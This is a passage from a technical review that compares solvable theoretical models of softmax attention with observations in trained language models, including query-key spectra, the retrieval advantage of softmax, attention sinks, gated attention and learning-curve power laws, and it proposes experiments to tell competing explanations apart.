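Boncoraglio and colleagues derive three features that also appear in trained transformers: a continuous bulk of singular values, isolated outliers and a low effective rank. They cite measurements by Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) and by Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), and describe the agreement as qualitative. They also cite studies that found rapidly decaying spectra in LLaMA models after pretraining, and found that these spectra persist through fine-tuning.

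Part of the low rank comes from the architecture. If d = 4,096 and d_k = 64, a head's query-key matrix has rank at most 64, or 1.6% of d, even before training. The theory is needed only to explain an effective rank below this limit, and it attributes it to weight decay on the query and key weights.

The outliers are harder to use as evidence. In the theory, they correspond to strong directions in the target matrix, but nobody knows the target matrix for language, so a suitable choice of target can produce almost any set of outliers. The bulk also has a simpler possible explanation. The random initial weights have a continuous spectrum too, and training may leave much of it in place. More training data should shrink a bulk made of sampling noise but need not shrink one left over from initialisation.

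Retraining a small language model at several strengths of weight decay and comparing the spectra would be more informative. In the example from the high-rank theory, the bulk ends at 1.5 and the outlier lies at 2.83, a ratio of 1.9. Raising the threshold ε from 0.5 to 1 at the same noise level moves them to 1 and 2.33, a ratio of 2.3, whereas proportional shrinkage would leave the ratio unchanged. Changing the weight decay may also change the noise level, so the comparison would have to fit both. The experiment should also apply the decay through the loss, as the theory does, because AdamW applies it differently.

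### Retrieval compared with general language ability

The clearest difference between softmax attention and alternatives that use less compute is in how well they find information in a long text. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* summarises experiments by Shen and colleagues (2024), who trained several architectures with matched parameter budgets, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. When the task was to find a fact hidden in a long unrelated text, softmax transformers consistently outperformed models with kernelised attention (the normalised kind usually called linear) and state-space models, which process text recurrently. All the architectures performed similarly on common-sense questions and text prediction.

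The single-location model fits this pattern because softmax has a large advantage when one token matters. In the regression models, the advantage disappears when the best strategy is to average many tokens. Barnfield and colleagues find a similar advantage in classification, so the result is somewhat robust. However, Duranthon and colleagues designed their task to explain the known gap in retrieval, so the gap itself is not a new prediction.

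Limited memory could explain the same gap. A kernelised head with 64 features per key compresses all earlier tokens into a matrix with 64 rows, so it can store at most 64 associations without interference. A softmax head keeps every earlier key and value. Results on associative recall, where the model reads pairs such as "A 2, B 8, C 4" and must answer 8 when asked for B, give some support to this explanation. According to *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, state-space models do better than attention on the basic task but worse when each sequence contains several queries.

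Two changes to the text would help separate the explanations. One is to add irrelevant text while keeping the number of facts fixed, which mainly tests whether a model can pick out a weak signal, the difficulty in the solvable model. The other is to add facts while keeping the length fixed, which mainly tests memory. Shen and colleagues' comparison intervenes on the architecture, but it changes both selection and memory, so it cannot show which one matters.

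### Attention sinks and gates

Many heads in trained language models put most of their attention on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. In the three models that Yongzhong Xu studied, 52% to 81% of heads were sink heads by the end of training. The solvable models suggest a more specific mechanism for attention sinks than for any other observation. In the single-location model, heads that point the wrong way add noise because standard softmax cannot switch them off, and an extra term in the denominator solves this problem. A sink token whose value contributes almost nothing can have the same effect.

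An attention sink can hold most of a head's attention over long contexts. Among 4,096 tokens, a head puts 99% of its attention on the first token if that token's score is 12.9 higher than every other token's. Doubling the context reduces the share only to 98%. Sok and colleagues found that strong sink heads stayed concentrated on the sink as the context grew, and that removing any one of them barely changed accuracy. The sink token still matters, since models trained with the marker can perform much worse without it.

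The timing is also compatible with the theory. In OLMo 1B, the induction circuit appeared after 23 billion training tokens, but only 7% of heads were sink heads at 117 billion. By the next checkpoint, at 264 billion, the share was 70%. Heads may therefore specialise first and need a way to switch off later. The interval between those two checkpoints is too wide to show whether the change was abrupt, and in the other two models it was gradual.

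The location of the sinks fits the theory less well. Yongzhong Xu found none in the first two layers at any checkpoint. They appeared first in the middle of each network, and in OLMo 1B the third layer acquired them after about 26 times as many training tokens as the fifth. A one-layer theory does not explain this pattern. A sink may be of little use to heads in the first layers, whose input is mostly the tokens themselves.

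*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which Sagitova and colleagues cite, comes closest to a successful intervention. In that work, adding a gate to each head's output improved performance. The single-location model predicts such an improvement, but a gate also adds parameters and another nonlinearity, either of which could help for other reasons.

The theory also makes a prediction that could distinguish these causes. In simulations of the single-location model, heads that could switch off became more distinct, and removing many of them did more harm. If the same mechanism operates in language models, a gated model should tolerate less pruning than an ungated model of equal quality. If the improvement comes only from extra parameters, there is no reason to expect this difference.

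### How much a resemblance proves

Simple models can show which ingredients are sufficient for a late split: two softmax heads, a signal with a varying sign and random initial weights are enough, without depth, feed-forward networks or language. They can also separate causes that normal training combines. When a language model is trained on fresh text at every step, training time and the amount of data grow together. An ability may then appear late because the model had been trained on too little data, or because SGD had not yet escaped a saddle. Catteau and colleagues can calculate the two effects separately and show when they have the same origin. Comparing several solvable models, as Sagitova and colleagues set out to do, also shows which results depend on the details of a single model.

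The main objection is that many models produce plateaus and power laws. Saad and Solla found plateaus in two-layer networks in the 1990s, and deep linear networks also learn in stages. If every candidate explanation predicts a plateau, observing one does not help choose between them.

Power laws have the same problem, with an added free parameter. Under weak weight decay, the high-rank theory predicts that the error falls as n raised to the power −1 + 1/(2γ), where γ describes the unknown target. As γ ranges from ½ to infinity, this exponent takes every value between 0 and −1, so a measured exponent of −0.3 would imply γ ≈ 0.71. The same exponents appear for the LASSO, a standard method for sparse regression, and for compressed sensing of matrices. Boncoraglio and colleagues take this as a sign of universality, but it also means that we cannot tell from the exponent alone whether attention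 is responsible.

The objection is strong when the evidence is only a resemblance between curves, but it weakens when a prediction has no free parameters. If someone estimated γ from the outliers of a trained query-key matrix and then correctly predicted the learning curve, the match would be much harder to dismiss. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) takes a step in this direction with a different kind of theory, calculating features from the leading terms of the gradient on web text and comparing them with the weights of individual heads in Pythia-1.4B. The similarity appeared at different speeds in different layers, and heads in the middle layer specialised sooner than those in the early and late layers. This kind of comparison tests the mechanism directly, and researchers could try it with solvable attention models too.

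In BERT, variation between seeds increased near the dataset size at which grammatical attention emerged, as expected near a continuous phase transition. Catteau and colleagues propose testing this further by training different models to convergence with an explicit weight penalty. They also suggest checking whether the critical dataset size stays the same across training procedures and how it changes with model size. If it stays the same, that would support a cause in the data, while a change with the optimiser would suggest that the training dynamics are responsible.

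The table lists which tests each explanation passes on the current evidence.

| Observation | Solvable result | Tests passed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and abilities emerge in stages | Heads move together, then split along successive directions | Prediction and robustness; mechanism and intervention in part | A predicted time or dataset size; an explanation for heads that lose their roles |
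| Many heads are removable | Networks with surplus heads contain spare ones | Intervention in part | Agreement on whether spare heads do harm; a predicted share of removable heads |
| Query-key spectra have a bulk, outliers and low effective rank | Noise, learned directions and weight decay produce them | Prediction in part; robustness among closely related models | A quantitative fit to a language model; retraining with different weight decay and more data |
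| Softmax leads at retrieval but not on general language tasks | Softmax selects one token from far weaker signals | Robustness; intervention in part | An experiment that separates selection from memory |
| Sinks and gates change attention | Heads need a way to switch off | Prediction; mechanism and intervention in part | The location of sinks across layers; pruning tests on matched gated and ungated models |
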